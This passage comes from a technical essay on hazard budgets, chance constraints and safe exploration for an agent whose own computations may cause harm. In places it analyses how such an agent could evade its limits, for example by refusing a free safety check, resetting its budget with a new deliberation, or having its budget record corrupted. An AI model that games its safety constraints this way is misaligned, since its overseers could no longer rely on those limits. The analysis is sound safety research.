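A Markov decision process without constraints always has an optimal policy that involves no chance. *State Augmented Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Calvo-Fullana, Paternain and colleagues, 2021) points out that with constraints the best policy is often random. *Budgeted Reinforcement Learning in Continuous State Space* (Carrara, Laroche and colleagues, 2019) gives a geometric reason. On a graph of expected gain against expected hazard, the mixtures of options fill a region, and the best ones lie on its upper edge. If the budget falls between two corners of that edge, the best choice is a mixture of the options at those corners. Here one corner is running only B and C (hazard 0.0001, gain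 5) and the other is running all three computations (hazard 0.0011, gain 15). The budget lies 40% of the way from the first to the second.

According to *Constrained Markov Decision Models with Weighted Discounted Rewards*, a discounted problem has an optimal policy in which randomising adds no more actions than there are constraints. With a single hazard budget, the agent therefore has to choose at random between two actions at most once.

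Even one coin is odd in this setting. A deliberation's hazard is 0.0001 when the coin rules A out and 0.0011, more than twice the budget, when it selects A, so it is never the budgeted 0.0005. One might object that if A is worth a hazard of 0.001, the agent should run it, and if it isn't, heads is no reason to run it. Someone setting the rule for a long series of deliberations can reply that over 1,000 of them, the coin adds 4,000 to the expected gain and 0.4 to the expected number of harms, while keeping the total expected hazard at the intended level. That reply is weaker for someone who deliberates only once. It also assumes that whoever set the budget cared about the average, when they may have meant that no single deliberation should exceed it.

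### The price inside the budget

The last section mentioned that a limit on hazard implies a price. The Lagrangian shows what the price is. It lets the agent exceed the limit but charges λ for each unit of excess hazard, and pays the agent at the same rate for hazard it leaves unused:

L = 10*x*_A + 4*x*_B + *x*_C − λ(0.001*x*_A + 0.0001*x*_B − 0.0005)

= (10 − 0.001λ)*x*_A + (4 − 0.0001λ)*x*_B + *x*_C + 0.0005λ

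For a given λ, the agent maximises L by running every computation whose coefficient in L is positive, as it did when hazard was counted as a loss in the expected value.

| Price λ | Computations run | Gain | Total hazard | Highest value of L |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Below 10,000 | A, B and C | 15 | 0.0011 | 15 − 0.0006λ |
| Exactly 10,000 | B and C, with or without A | 5 to 15 | 0.0001 to 0.0011 | 9 |
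| 10,000 to 40,000 | B and C | 5 | 0.0001 | 5 + 0.0004λ |
| Above 40,000 | C | 1 | 0 | 1 + 0.0005λ |

The extra term is never negative for a policy that meets the limit, so at any price, the highest value of L is an upper bound on the value achievable within the budget. The lowest of these bounds is 9, at a price of 10,000. The budget therefore acts like a loss of 10,000, which is twice the loss of 5,000 in the example and is the loss at which A's gain of 10 exactly offsets its hazard.

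The lowest bound equals the gain that the linear program found. *Constrained Reinforcement Learning Has Zero Duality Gap* (Paternain, Chamon and colleagues, 2019) proves that the two agree for discounted problems when rewards are bounded and some policy meets the limits with room to spare. Stopping at once does so here, since it has no hazard. The proof depends on randomisation. By mixing two policies, an agent can reach any point on the line between their results, so the best achievable gain is a concave function of the budget, which is enough to close the gap. In the example, an agent that could not randomise could gain only 5, and the gap would be 4. About two decades earlier, Altman had shown in *Constrained Markov decision processes with total cost criteria* that the linear program and its dual have no gap under suitable conditions. The result can fail if the limit has to hold for every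 model in a set, as a small example in *Rectified Robust Policy Optimization for Model-Uncertain Constrained Reinforcement Learning without Strong Duality* (2025) shows.

### Is a budget only a price set indirectly?

Paternain and colleagues note that budgets and penalties give the same set of best trade-offs. If the list of computations never changed, the designers' choice between a budget and a penalty would seem to matter little.

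The agent still can't determine what to do from the hazard penalty alone. At a penalty of 9,999 it always runs A, at 10,001 it never does, and at exactly 10,000 every probability of running A is equally good. Calvo-Fullana and colleagues give a similar example, in which an agent must spend at least one third of its time in each of two regions and as much of the rest as possible in a third region. Tossing a fair coin at every move achieves this. But if the agent receives a fixed reward for time in the first two regions, it either neglects them or settles in one of them for good, except at one critical reward, where every policy is equally good.

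Their solution raises the price after the agent falls short of a requirement and lowers it after the agent does better than required, so that the long-run average meets the requirement with probability one. A hazard price would rise after each deliberation that went over budget and fall after each that stayed under. Since running A exceeds the budget by 0.0006 and skipping it leaves 0.0004 of it unused, the agent would end up running A in two deliberations out of five. But their algorithm starts with a price of zero. If each deliberation that went over budget raised the price by 600, the agent would run A 17 times in a row before the price passed 10,000. When harm is irreversible, starting with a high price and letting it fall would be wiser.

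A budget and a fixed price also lead to different choices when the gains change. If A's gain were 100 instead of 10, an agent with a fixed price of 10,000 would always run A. A would now bring more gain per unit of hazard than B, so an agent with the budget would use all of it on A and run A with probability 0.5, at an implied price of 100,000. The difference matters most if an adversary can make dangerous thoughts look valuable, as in Coral's case. At a fixed price of 10,000, the agent would accept a hazard of almost 0.1 for an apparent gain of 1,000. With the budget, its estimated hazard stays at or below 0.0005 however large the gain appears.

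Defenders of expected value have a good reply: letting the trade-off between hazard and value vary across deliberations wastes hazard. Suppose running A would gain 100 in one deliberation and 1 in another. With a separate budget for each, the agent runs A with probability 0.5 in the first and 0.4 in the second, and runs B only in the second. Including the gains from C, the expected total gain is 56.4. If the agent could pool the budgets, it would use all of the hazard to run A in the first deliberation, and the total gain would be 102 for the same total hazard.

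A budget can also be too permissive. If A's gain were only 1, its net value at a loss of 5,000 would be 1 − 5 = −4, but an agent that maximised gain within the budget would still run it with probability 0.4, because some of the hazard budget was unused. The designers can prevent this by subtracting expected harm from the gain as well as limiting hazard. With the original numbers, this doesn't change what the agent does, and the limit adds a penalty of 5,000 per unit of hazard to the 5,000 already in the objective. But the designers again have to estimate the loss.

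### Plans that fail a second look

Suppose the agent tosses its coin and the coin selects A, which has a hazard of 0.001. If the agent checks the limit of 0.0005 again at this point, it refuses to run A. This happens every time the coin selects A, so the agent never runs A, and its expected gain falls from 9 to 5.

Reconsidering after tails causes the opposite problem. The agent has used none of its hazard budget on A, so by the same reasoning it may toss the coin again. If it runs A whenever the coin selects it, allowing up to three tosses raises the probability of running A to 78% and the expected total hazard to about 0.0009.

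Haviv's *On constrained Markov decision processes* (1996) drew attention to this kind of inconsistency with a constrained process whose only optimal policy violates Bellman's principle of optimality. Under that principle, the rest of an optimal plan should still be optimal from any state the agent reaches partway through. Chong, Miller and Adaska (2011) explain how the example works in *On Bellman's principle with inequality constraints*. The agent must spend no more than 12.5% of its time in bad states on average. It has a 50% chance of ending up in a part of the process where it earns nothing and spends 20% of its time in bad states. Otherwise, it can choose between a safer option that pays $10 a step and a riskier one that pays $20 but puts it in bad states 10% of the time. The riskier option breaks the limit when judged from the start, because the average would be 15%, but it is within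 the limit when judged from the point where the agent makes the choice.

In Haviv's case, the original plan is stricter than a plan made afresh would be. In the coin example it is looser, as it is in an example from Chong and colleagues. Someone has a tiny chance of winning the lottery and wants to limit the expected share of time they spend broke to 30%. If the chance of winning is below 1 in 11, the best plan is to squander the winnings, because going broke after such an unlikely win barely affects the average.

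A budget for expected hazard permits the same recklessness. Suppose the agent expects to meet some situation with probability 0.0004. It could run B and also plan to run a computation in that situation that was certain to cause serious harm, and its expected total hazard would be exactly 0.0005. If the agent has underestimated how likely the situation is, or if an adversary can bring it about, the limit gives almost no protection.

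### Carrying the remaining budget forward

Chong and colleagues show that the original plan remains optimal if the limit changes along the way. In Haviv's process, the limit at the choice is 5%, because the other branch has used the rest. In the three-computation example, the limit for the whole deliberation becomes 0.0011 if the coin selects A and 0.0001 if it doesn't.

This makes the agent's limit depend on events that it knows did not happen, which is hard to accept. Haviv preferred limits that hold on every path with probability one. But no policy could meet such a limit in his own example, because with probability one half the agent spends 20% of its time in bad states whatever it does. Chong and colleagues conclude that a limit should apply only to the consequences of decisions. Dangers that a thinking agent would face anyway should therefore not count against its budget for thoughts.

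A limit on every path is easy to enforce if the agent tracks how much of the budget it has used. *Sauté RL* (Sootla, Cowen-Rivers and colleagues, 2022) makes the remaining budget part of the state. It starts at the full amount, and each action's hazard reduces it. Once it falls below zero, the agent faces an infinite penalty, or in practice a large finite one. The problem is then an ordinary Markov decision process, so Bellman's principle holds again, and the best action depends on both the situation and the remaining budget. Hay and colleagues' suggestion of including the amount of past computing in the state works the same way.

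Sootla and colleagues compared this method with algorithms that limited hazard only on average. On a simulated double pendulum, the other algorithms met the average limit by favouring the task from some starting positions and safety from others. With Sootla's method, which includes the remaining budget in the state, every test run on a simpler pendulum stayed within the limit, but a few runs exceeded it on more complicated simulated robot tasks. Raising the penalty from 0 to 100 reduced violations on the double pendulum, but some violations returned at 10,000 and above, probably because such large numbers disrupted training. The method also does nothing to prevent violations during training, a serious weakness if a single violation could be irreversible.

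Of the three computations, the method runs B and C but never A, because A's hazard is larger than the whole budget. The expected gain is 5, so consistency reduces the agent's expected gain by 4. The limit on the sum of the estimated hazards holds with probability one, but the harm itself can still happen, with a probability of up to 0.0005 if the estimates are right.

Carrara and colleagues' version keeps the expected gain at 9. Their agent chooses its next budget along with its next action, and the possible next budgets must average to no more than the current one. Before tossing the coin, the agent assigns itself 0.0011 for heads and 0.0001 for tails, which average to 0.0005. A is then within budget after heads, and after tails there is no budget left for another toss. Carrara and colleagues could not prove that their algorithm always converges, although it did in their experiments with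 a dialogue system and simulated driving. The agent can still make reckless plans for unlikely situations, since only the average has to stay within the limit.

*Beyond Hard Constraints* (2026) uses this idea for agents that learn from recorded data, adding the remaining budget to the state. A computation that corrupts the agent could also corrupt its record of the budget, so it would be safer to keep that record where the agent's reasoning cannot change it.

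### How long the budget has to last

A limit means little until someone says what period it covers. An agent that receives a new budget of 0.0005 for each deliberation, and spends it all, has this chance of causing at least one harm in 1,000 deliberations, if the harms are independent:

1 − (1 − 0.0005)^1000 ≈ 0.39

After 10,000 deliberations it is over 99%. Each deliberation meets its limit, but the limit says nothing about their number.

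The 39% figure depends on independence. Without it, the chance of harm could be as high as 50%, the sum of the 1,000 budgets, or far lower. Suppose that A does harm if and only if the agent has a certain flaw, and that the flaw has a probability of 0.001. Then A adds at most 0.001 to the chance of harm, however often the agent runs it. But the coin is then almost useless, because after ten deliberations the agent has a 99% chance of having run A at least once.

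Making one budget last for all 1,000 deliberations keeps the total chance of harm at 0.0005, but the total gain is only 1,020, compared with 9,000 when the budget is renewed each time. C still runs every time and contributes 1,000. B runs only five times, which adds 20, and A never runs. A looser total limit of 1% allows 0.00001 per deliberation, enough to run B one time in ten, and raises the total gain to 1,400.

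A longer period can also make the coin unnecessary. If the agent has a single budget of 0.0025 for five deliberations, it can run B and C in all five and A in exactly two. The average gain is 9, as with the coin, and the total estimated hazard never exceeds the budget. An agent that keeps a running total of its hazard can follow this plan without being tempted to toss the coin again.

The designers, not the agent, should decide where one period ends and the next begins. If the agent could end a deliberation and start a new one on the same question, it could renew its budget indefinitely.

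### When the hazard estimates are too low

All these limits apply to estimated hazards. If the true hazard of every computation is at most *k* times its estimate, then adding up over the computations gives

true expected hazard ≤ *k* × 0.0005

The same factor applies to the total. With *k* = 10, the true hazard could be 0.005 per deliberation, and the chance of at least one harm in 1,000 independent deliberations would rise from 39% to over 99%. If the hazards of all three computations in the example are at the top of their plausible ranges, the randomised policy's true hazard is 0.4 × 0.01 + 0.0002 + 0.0004 = 0.0046, about nine times the budget.

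Designers who trust a value of *k* can divide the budget by it. With *k* = 10, the budget becomes 0.00005, and the agent always runs C, runs B half the time and never runs A, for a gain of 3. This does not protect against C, because its estimated hazard of zero fits within even the smaller budget, while its true hazard could be 0.0004.

A fixed allowance covers such cases. If each true hazard exceeds its estimate by at most ε, and the agent runs *N* computations, then

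true expected hazard ≤ 0.0005 + ε × E[*N*]

The randomised policy runs 2.4 computations on average, so with ε = 0.0004 the bound is 0.00146, almost three times the budget. The error now grows with the number of computations. An agent that runs 1,000 computations, each with an unnoticed hazard of 0.00001, adds 0.01 to its total expected hazard, which is 20 times the budget.

Hay and colleagues' bound on the number of computations helps limit unnoticed hazard. It still holds under a hazard budget because the agent can still stop at once, and an optimal agent never does worse than that. In the prediction task, knowing θ exactly would be worth 1/2 and each sample reduces the payoff by 0.01, so an optimal agent draws at most 50 samples on average. An unnoticed hazard of 0.00001 per sample could then add at most 0.0005, as much as the entire budget. This protection weakens as the reduction per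 sample shrinks, and it disappears if computing doesn't reduce the payoff at all. A small penalty on every computation, including those that look harmless, would restore it.

Both bounds require every estimate, not just the average, to be within the stated error, because a budget directs the agent to the computations with the lowest estimates. In the earlier example, 100 computations each had a true hazard of 0.003, but the estimates for half of them were a third of that. A budgeted agent uses its entire 0.0005 on that half, so its true hazard is 0.0015, three times the limit. The agent that ran every computation with a positive net value had the same error in each one, but it ran 50 of them, for a true total of 0.15. The budget therefore limits how much an agent can lose by underestimating hazards. If A's hazard is really 0.01 and the other estimates are correct, the randomised policy loses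 11.5 on average, while running all three computations loses 35.5.

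## A limit on the probability of harm

The budget in the last section limits the sum of the hazards, but designers could limit the probability of harm instead. A chance constraint requires the probability of a bad event to stay below a fixed limit. Here the bad event is at least one serious harm during the deliberation, and the limit is again 0.0005.

A chance constraint can apply to each step or to the whole sequence. Ono and Williams (2008), in *Iterative Risk Allocation*, use a racing car to explain the difference. An individual constraint limits the probability that the car hits a wall at each instant, while a joint constraint limits the probability of a crash anywhere between start and goal. They consider the joint constraint more natural for the system's operator. The joint constraint also suits hazardous thought better, because a limit on each computation does not limit the number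 of computations.

### Probability of harm and expected number of harms

Let *N* be the number of serious harms in a deliberation. The budget limits E[*N*], the joint chance constraint limits P(*N* ≥ 1), and

P(*N* ≥ 1) ≤ E[*N*]

The two sides are equal when *N* can only be 0 or 1. This happens when a harm ends the deliberation, for example by destroying the agent. An agent that plans to run A and then B reaches B only if A did no harm, so the expected number of harms is 0.001 + 0.999 × 0.0001 = 0.0010999, the same as the probability of at least one. For a single irreversible harm, the chance constraint is therefore an expected-hazard budget, as long as the agent counts only the computations it reaches.

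The limits differ when more than one harm can occur. Suppose three computations exploit the same flaw, which exists with probability 0.0005, and each causes one harm if the flaw exists. Running all three causes an average of 0.0015 harms, three times the budget, but the probability of at least one harm is only 0.0005, so the chance constraint allows it.

A chance constraint also gives the agent no reason for caution after the first harm. Schmid, Fochesato and colleagues (2023), in *Computing Optimal Joint Chance Constrained Control Policies*, show that an optimal policy must also track whether anything has gone wrong yet. Once something has, nothing the agent does can make the sequence safe again, so the policy just minimises its ordinary objective. The constraint would not stop an agent that had already harmed one simulated person from harming others, whereas under an expected-hazard budget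 each further harm would still count.

A chance constraint also doesn't distinguish between harms of different sizes. A 0.0005 chance of losing 5,000 and a 0.0005 chance of losing 5 million both just meet the constraint, although the expected losses are 2.5 and 2,500. A budget can weight each hazard by its size, but many small harms can then use up as much of it as one catastrophe. Designers who object to treating these as equal could set a separate chance constraint for each level of severity, with a much lower limit for the worst.

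In the three-computation example, if the hazards are independent, the agent can run A with probability 0.40004 instead of 0.4, which raises its expected gain only from 9 to 9.0004. Schmid and colleagues prove that the best policy is again a mixture of at most two deterministic policies, so the agent still uses the coin from the last section.

### Dividing the limit among the steps

The exact probability of at least one harm is often hard to calculate, because it depends on how all the steps interact. The usual solution is to give each step *k* its own allowance δₖ and rely on the union bound, or Boole's inequality:

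P(at least one harm) ≤ Σ P(harm at step *k*) ≤ Σ δₖ ≤ Δ

Here Δ is the limit for the whole sequence. Any set of allowances that adds up to Δ is safe, but some waste much more of the limit than others.

Ono and Williams treat the allowances as a resource to distribute. Their method is for a vehicle that random disturbances push off course. Each allowance translates into a safety margin, the distance that the planned path must keep from an obstacle at that step, and a smaller allowance means a wider margin. Their algorithm works as follows:

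1. Divide Δ equally among all the constraints.
2. Find the cheapest path that keeps every margin.
3. Where the path stays further from an obstacle than its margin requires, reduce the allowance part of the way towards the risk the path really runs there.
4. Share the freed risk equally among the constraints that the path presses against, which narrows their margins.
5. Repeat until the cost stops falling, or until the path presses against all of the constraints or none.

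The objective value never rises from one round to the next, because removing unused risk keeps the current path available and adding risk elsewhere can only make more paths available. The algorithm is not guaranteed to find the best allocation.

Ono and Williams tested the new algorithm on 237 randomly generated problems, with the probability of failure limited to 0.05. Its paths required an average control effort of 0.0906 and failed with probability 0.0378, and each problem took 0.33 seconds. A method that approximates the disturbances with random samples required an effort of 0.0959 and took 212 seconds. An older method based on a very cautious bound took only 0.05 seconds but required an effort of 0.3502. Its paths failed less than once in 100,000 attempts, so it used almost none of the permitted risk.

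*Covariance Steering with Optimal Risk Allocation* (2020) reports a similar pattern in another control problem, with a risk limit of 0.03. Equal allowances left the true risk far below the limit, while iterative allocation brought the risk very close to it.

The same idea works for the three computations if the agent can randomise. An equal split gives each an allowance of about 0.000167. B needs only 0.0001 and C has an estimated hazard of zero, while A's allowance lets the agent run it one time in six. The expected gain is 6.67. Moving the unused allowances to A raises its allowance to 0.0004 and the expected gain to 9. This leaves C with no allowance, although its true hazard might be 0.0004. Reallocation takes slack from the steps that look safest, which leaves no margin if their hazards were underestimated.

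### Choosing where to land on Mars

Space missions already use explicit limits on the probability of failure. Before the rovers Spirit and Opportunity entered the Martian atmosphere, ground operators checked whether each rover's probability of landing safely was above a threshold, 91% for Spirit and 96% for Opportunity, to decide whether to correct its trajectory. In *Chance-Constrained Dynamic Programming with Application to Risk-Aware Robotic Space Exploration*, Ono, Pavone and colleagues (2014) wanted spacecraft to manage such risks themselves.

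Their method uses the union bound to replace the joint chance constraint with a limit on the expected number of failures. This makes the problem a constrained Markov decision process, which they solve by adding a penalty for failure, as in the last section. For a given penalty, the algorithm works backwards from the final step to find the best policy. It then adjusts the penalty until the expected number of failures is just within the limit, which typically takes 10 to 30 rounds.

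They simulated a landing in a 2-by-2-kilometre area of real Martian terrain, with steep slopes and rocks marked as unsafe. The lander could correct its course at three stages, each with some random error. They sought to minimise the distance the rover would then have to drive to visit its scientific targets.

| Limit on failure | Calculated risk | Expected drive |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.990% | 637.81 m |
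| 0.1% | 0.0160% | 644.82 m |
| 0.01% | 0.0094% | 645.54 m |

Making the limit a hundred times stricter added less than 8 metres to the drive. A limit is attractive when extra safety adds so little driving, because the safer site is clearly worth it even if nobody has put a value on a lost spacecraft. In the middle row, the plan used only about a sixth of the permitted risk. When each failure is given a weight of about 800 metres of driving, the best landing site jumps from one scientific target to another with fewer obstacles nearby, and no weight gives a risk of exactly 0.1%. An agent that refuses to toss a coin to decide whether to choose A leaves most of its budget unused for the same reason.

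These calculations rely on detailed images of the ground and a model of the lander's errors. An agent judging its own thoughts has no comparable data about hazards. It could run the same algorithm on guessed hazards, but the results would be much less precise than their decimal places suggest.

### How cautious the union bound is

The union bound is exact when at most one of the harms can happen. *Probabilistic Planning for Continuous Dynamic Systems under Bounded Risk* (2014) gives the example of two separate obstacles, since a vehicle that hits one cannot also hit the other. If the harms are independent, the bound exceeds the true probability by at most about Δ²/2, or roughly one in 8 million when the limit Δ is 0.0005. The paper notes that users usually choose limits below 1%, where the excess is very small.

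Ono and colleagues measured the gap on a path-planning problem by simulating each plan 10,000 times.

| Limit | Upper bound from the sum | Simulated failure rate | Gap in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 8.70% | 8.05% | 0.65 |
| 1% | 0.95% | 0.81% | 0.14 |
| 0.1% | 0.09% | 0.06% | 0.03 |

The union bound explains only the gap in the last column. The rest of the unused risk comes from the problem's shape and the solver's tolerance. The bottom row amounts to about six failures, too few to measure the gap precisely.

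Dependence between harms can make the bound much looser. *Iterative Decomposition of Joint Chance Constraints in OPF* (2020), on power grid operation, argues that the bound remains markedly conservative even with the best allocation, because it leaves out the chance that several limits are violated together. Schmid and colleagues add that the problem worsens over long periods. In the racing example, a car that has drifted towards a wall at one instant is probably still near it at the next, so adding up the risks counts much of the same danger twice.

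Computations could have the same problem. If 50 computations each have a hazard of 0.0001, and all of them depend on one flaw, the true probability of harm from running them all is 0.0001. The union bound adds the hazards to get 0.005, and a limit of 0.0005 would stop the agent after five computations. *Stochastic Model Predictive Control with Online Risk Allocation and Feedback Gain Selection* (2026) still uses the bound to split a joint constraint into individual ones. The bound holds however the hazards are related, which makes it very useful to an agent that does not know how they are related. It offers no protection if the estimates of the individual hazards are too low.

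### When it is better not to know

A hazard estimate can change as the agent learns. If the agent reapplies its limit after each new piece of information, it can have a reason to avoid learning.

Good's theorem states that, in ordinary decision theory, free information never lowers expected value. The expected value of perfect information is the expected benefit of learning the truth before choosing, and according to *The Value of Information and Stochastic Programming*, it is an upper bound on what any investigation is worth. Blau (1974), in *Stochastic Programming and Decision Analysis*, gave an example in which a chance constraint reverses both results. Sample information, which is only partial, had negative value, and perfect information had an even lower value.

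For example, suppose a risky act gains 10 and does serious harm with probability 0.05, which is also the limit on the probability of harm. Abstaining gains nothing. The agent compares plans only by their gain, because the limit is meant to control the harm. Without further information, it chooses the risky act and expects to gain 10.

Now suppose someone offers to tell the agent, for free, whether the act will do harm. With probability 0.05 the answer is yes. The probability of harm is then 1, so the agent has to abstain. With probability 0.95 the answer is no, and the agent acts and gains 10. Its expected gain is 9.5 with the information and 10 without it, so perfect information is worth −0.5 and the agent prefers not to know.

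Partial information can reduce the agent's expected value by less than full information does. For example, a test might detect 40% of the harmful cases and never give a false alarm. Such a test raises an alarm 2% of the time, and when it does not, the probability of harm falls to about 0.031. The agent expects 9.8, so the test is worth −0.2, compared with −0.5 for full information, which is the same ranking as in Blau's example.

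A nearly worthless hint can do far more damage. Suppose it raises the probability of harm to 0.0501 half the time and lowers it to 0.0499 otherwise. The agent then has to abstain half the time.

| What the agent learns first | Expected gain | Probability of harm |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 10 | 0.05 |
| The truth | 9.5 | 0 |
| Result of the 40% test | 9.8 | 0.03 |
| The weak hint | 5 | 0.025 |

The limit can also make information seem too valuable. If the initial probability of harm is 0.06, the agent cannot take the act without learning more, and learning the truth is worth 9.4. A test that detects only about 18% of the harmful cases, again without false alarms, is worth 9.89. When it finds nothing, the probability of harm drops to exactly 0.05 and the agent may proceed. The agent would choose the poor test over the truth because the poor test more often leaves it free to act.

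Li and Pozzi (2021), in *Information Avoidance and Overvaluation in Sequential Decision Making under Epistemic Constraints*, find both effects in the maintenance of structures. In their example, the owner of an ageing component must repair it whenever the probability of damage is above 35%. A repair costs half as much as a failure for the owner, but only a quarter as much for society. Without this rule, the owner would wait until the probability reached about 60%. Just below the legal threshold, the owner would therefore pay to avoid a free inspection, because a bad result would force a repair that the owner considers unnecessary. Just above the threshold, the inspection is worth more than it would be without the rule, because it may remove the obligation to repair. More precise information was usually, but not always, worth more.

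Avoidance was weaker when the threshold took the inspection into account. The best threshold for society rose to 44% with a noisy sensor and to 52% with a better one, closer to what the owner wanted.

An agent with a hazard limit is in the owner's position when it decides whether to examine a dangerous thought. Suppose the limit in the three-computation example is 0.0011 instead of 0.0005, just enough to run A, B and C for a gain of 15. Suppose again that A's hazard is 0.01 with a probability of about 5% and 0.0005 otherwise, and that a free and harmless check would reveal which. If the check revealed the higher figure, the agent would have to give up A, so checking would lower its expected gain to 14.47. The agent therefore refuses the check, although it would almost halve the total hazard, from 0.0011 to 0.00057. With a loss of 5,000 per harm, that reduction is worth about 2.6, five times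 the gain the agent would lose by checking.

Designers could require such checks instead of leaving them to the agent. They would then have to decide which checks matter, because an agent forced to take in every weak hint could lose half its gain, as in the table.

### Applying the limit to the whole plan

The anomaly disappears if the limit applies once, before the agent learns anything, to the whole plan. A plan *d* assigns an act *d*(*e*) to each possible piece of evidence *e*. The agent's problem is to

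maximise Σₑ P(*e*) gain(*d*(*e*))

subject to Σₑ P(*e*) P(harm | *e*, *d*(*e*)) ≤ 0.05

As in the proof of Good's theorem, the agent can always ignore the evidence. Doing so leaves the overall probability of harm unchanged, so the plan still meets the limit. Free information can therefore no longer make the agent worse off by its own measure.

In the invented case, the best plan is to take the risky act whatever the answer. This plan has an expected value of 10 and an overall probability of harm of 0.05. But one time in 20, the agent learns that the act is certain to cause harm and takes it anyway. An expected-hazard budget also permits this reckless behavior in unlikely situations.

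Schmid and colleagues warn of this behaviour in their setting, where the limit also covers the whole sequence from the start. When every safe option scores poorly on the objective, an optimal policy may choose one that is likely to be unsafe, and they expect many people to find such policies "controversial". The Mars planner also evaluates its limit from the starting state, so better observations during the descent cannot make its plan worse. However, the constraint alone does not rule out a risky attempt after an unlucky one.

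A limit reapplied after learning is stricter than one applied only in advance. If the probability of harm is at most 0.05 after every possible result, the average over the results is also at most 0.05, so any plan that passes the repeated test also passes the advance one. The repeated test is also less sensitive to mistakes in the initial estimate when the information is good. Suppose the true chance of the bad case is 0.2. The agent with the advance limit does harm 20% of the time, four times what the designers intended. An agent that learns whether the bad case holds and reapplies the limit never does harm, although it would prefer not to have this information.

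Much of the trouble comes from leaving harm out of the objective. If the agent also subtracts a loss greater than 10 for harm, it has its own reason to abstain when it learns that the act is harmful. With the advance limit, it then expects to gain 9.5 if it learns the truth before acting. It does no harm and still has no reason to avoid free information. The designers only need to be sure that a serious harm is worse than forgoing a gain of 10, which is much easier to judge than the exact size of the loss.

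Subtracting the loss only partly fixes the problem with reapplying the limit. With a loss of 100, the risky act is worth 10 − 0.05 × 100 = 5 to an uninformed agent, and learning the truth raises this to 9.5. But the weak hint lowers it to about 2.5, because the agent still has to abstain whenever the probability of harm is 0.0501. The hint becomes harmless only if the loss is about 200, which makes the act worth almost nothing at the limit. With that loss, an agent that maximised expected value would stop at the same probability without a limit.

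### The dispute over Blau's example

Abraham Charnes and William Cooper, who had introduced chance-constrained programming in the 1950s, answered Blau in *A Comment on Blau's Dilemma in "Stochastic Programming" and Bayesian Decision Analysis* (1975). They separate the dilemma into two parts: both kinds of information have negative value, and perfect information is worth less than a sample. They also complain that Blau only sketches his broad objections about Bayesian and classical statistics. This criticism concerns the lessons he drew and would not by itself remove the negative values.

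Hogan, Morris and Thompson (1981), in *Decision Problems Under Risk and Chance Constrained Programming*, criticized the method much more harshly. They compared it with stochastic programming with recourse, which models both the corrective action a decision maker can take after learning what has happened and the cost of that action. They used a distinction between mathematical and economic equivalence to argue that much of practical use is lost in moving between the two kinds of model. They found little evidence that people applied chance constraints carefully enough, and concluded that the method was "seriously deficient as a modeling technique".

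In the invented case, two models choose the same act but value information differently. An uninformed agent takes the risky act whether it has a limit of 0.05 or has no limit and subtracts a loss of 100. But learning the truth is worth −0.5 to the agent that reapplies the limit and +4.5 to the one that subtracts the loss. Someone who chose the loss because it reproduced the constrained choice would get even the sign of the value of information wrong.

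Four years later, the argument depended on this kind of equivalence. In *Use of Sample Information in Stochastic Recourse and Chance-Constrained Programming Models*, Jagannathan (1985) considers a decision maker who knows the general form of a probability distribution but not one of its parameters, and who can observe a random sample before deciding. He uses Bayesian methods to derive the sample's value for models with recourse, then obtains similar results for chance-constrained models. Under his treatment, information seemed to have its usual properties.

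LaValle objected in *Response to "Use of Sample Information in Stochastic Recourse and Chance-Constrained Programming Models"* (1987) that Jagannathan, by introducing a utility function, had replaced the chance-constrained problem with one of maximising expected utility, which is not equivalent. That information behaves normally in the new problem therefore does not refute examples like Blau's. Nau's *Blau's Dilemma Revisited* (1987) re-examined the exchange and used one of Jagannathan's numerical examples to illustrate how hard it is to explain the value of information within chance-constrained programming.

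LaValle's objection seems right, and it matters for hazardous thought. A utility function removes the anomaly with information by putting a figure on the loss, so designers who chose a limit because they could not estimate that figure cannot explain the anomaly away like this. They can still apply the limit to the whole plan in advance, but unless the agent also counts harm as a loss, they must accept that it may sometimes do harm knowingly.

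## Running only computations certified as safe

Budgets and chance constraints use the agent's best estimates, so they allow C even though it may be unsafe. Safe exploration requires more evidence. The agent starts with a few computations it already knows are safe and adds another only when an upper bound on that computation's hazard falls below a fixed threshold.

Engineers developed this approach for robots and medical devices that have to learn by trial and error but must not make certain mistakes. The theorems are about physical settings and movements, so using them to choose computations extends them beyond their original subject.

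Suppose the threshold is 0.00025, half the hazard budget in the three-computation example. The upper bounds are the tops of the plausible ranges: 0.01 for A, 0.0002 for B and 0.0004 for C. Only B qualifies, so the agent runs B and gains 4. If B does no harm and this lowers the bound on C to 0.0002, the agent can run C too, which brings the total gain to 5. A never qualifies, because even the bottom of its range, 0.0005, is twice the threshold.

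An agent with a budget and no coin also runs B and C and gains 5, but its safety guarantee is weaker. At the start, the upper bounds on B and C add up to 0.0006, which exceeds the budget of 0.0005. An agent that waits for C's bound to fall keeps the sum at 0.0004, so it stays within the budget even if both hazards are as high as they could plausibly be.

The threshold limits the hazard of each computation but not the number of computations, so it does not replace the budget. It also does not account for gain. C's break-even hazard is 0.0002, so C might be worth nothing even after it qualifies.

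The example assumed that the agent learns something about C by running B. Safe exploration depends on such assumptions, and its best-known algorithm makes them explicit.

### How SafeOpt enlarges a safe set

Sui and colleagues introduced the SafeOpt algorithm in 2015. Fiedler, Menn and colleagues describe it in detail in *On Safety in Safe Bayesian Optimization* (2024) and examine whether its guarantee holds in practice. SafeOpt can be used, for example, to tune a medical treatment. An unknown function *f* gives the patient's comfort score at each setting *x*, and a setting is safe if that score is at or above a threshold. Each trial measures *f*(*x*) with random noise.

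The algorithm needs at least one setting that is safe to begin with. It also needs a measure of the distance d(*x*, *x′*) between settings and a number *L* that limits how fast the score can change:

|*f*(*x*) − *f*(*x′*)| ≤ *L* × d(*x*, *x′*)

Mathematicians call *L* a Lipschitz constant. Each round then has five steps:

1. Fit a statistical model to the trials so far, and compute a lower bound ℓ(*x*) and an upper bound u(*x*) on the score of every setting.
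2. Add a setting *x′* to the safe set if some safe setting *x* satisfies ℓ(*x*) − *L* × d(*x*, *x′*) ≥ threshold.
3. Find the safe settings that could still be the best, which are those whose upper bound is at least as high as every safe setting's lower bound.
4. Find the safe settings that could enlarge the safe set, because a score as high as their upper bound would certify a new setting.
5. From the settings found in steps 3 and 4, try the one with the widest gap between its bounds.

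For example, suppose a score of 5 or more is safe and scores change by at most 1 per unit of distance. If a setting is certain to score at least 8, every setting within 3 units of it is also safe. *Safe Controller Optimization for Quadrotors with Gaussian Processes*, from 2015, applied SafeOpt to small flying robots, starting from the parameters of a controller that was already safe.

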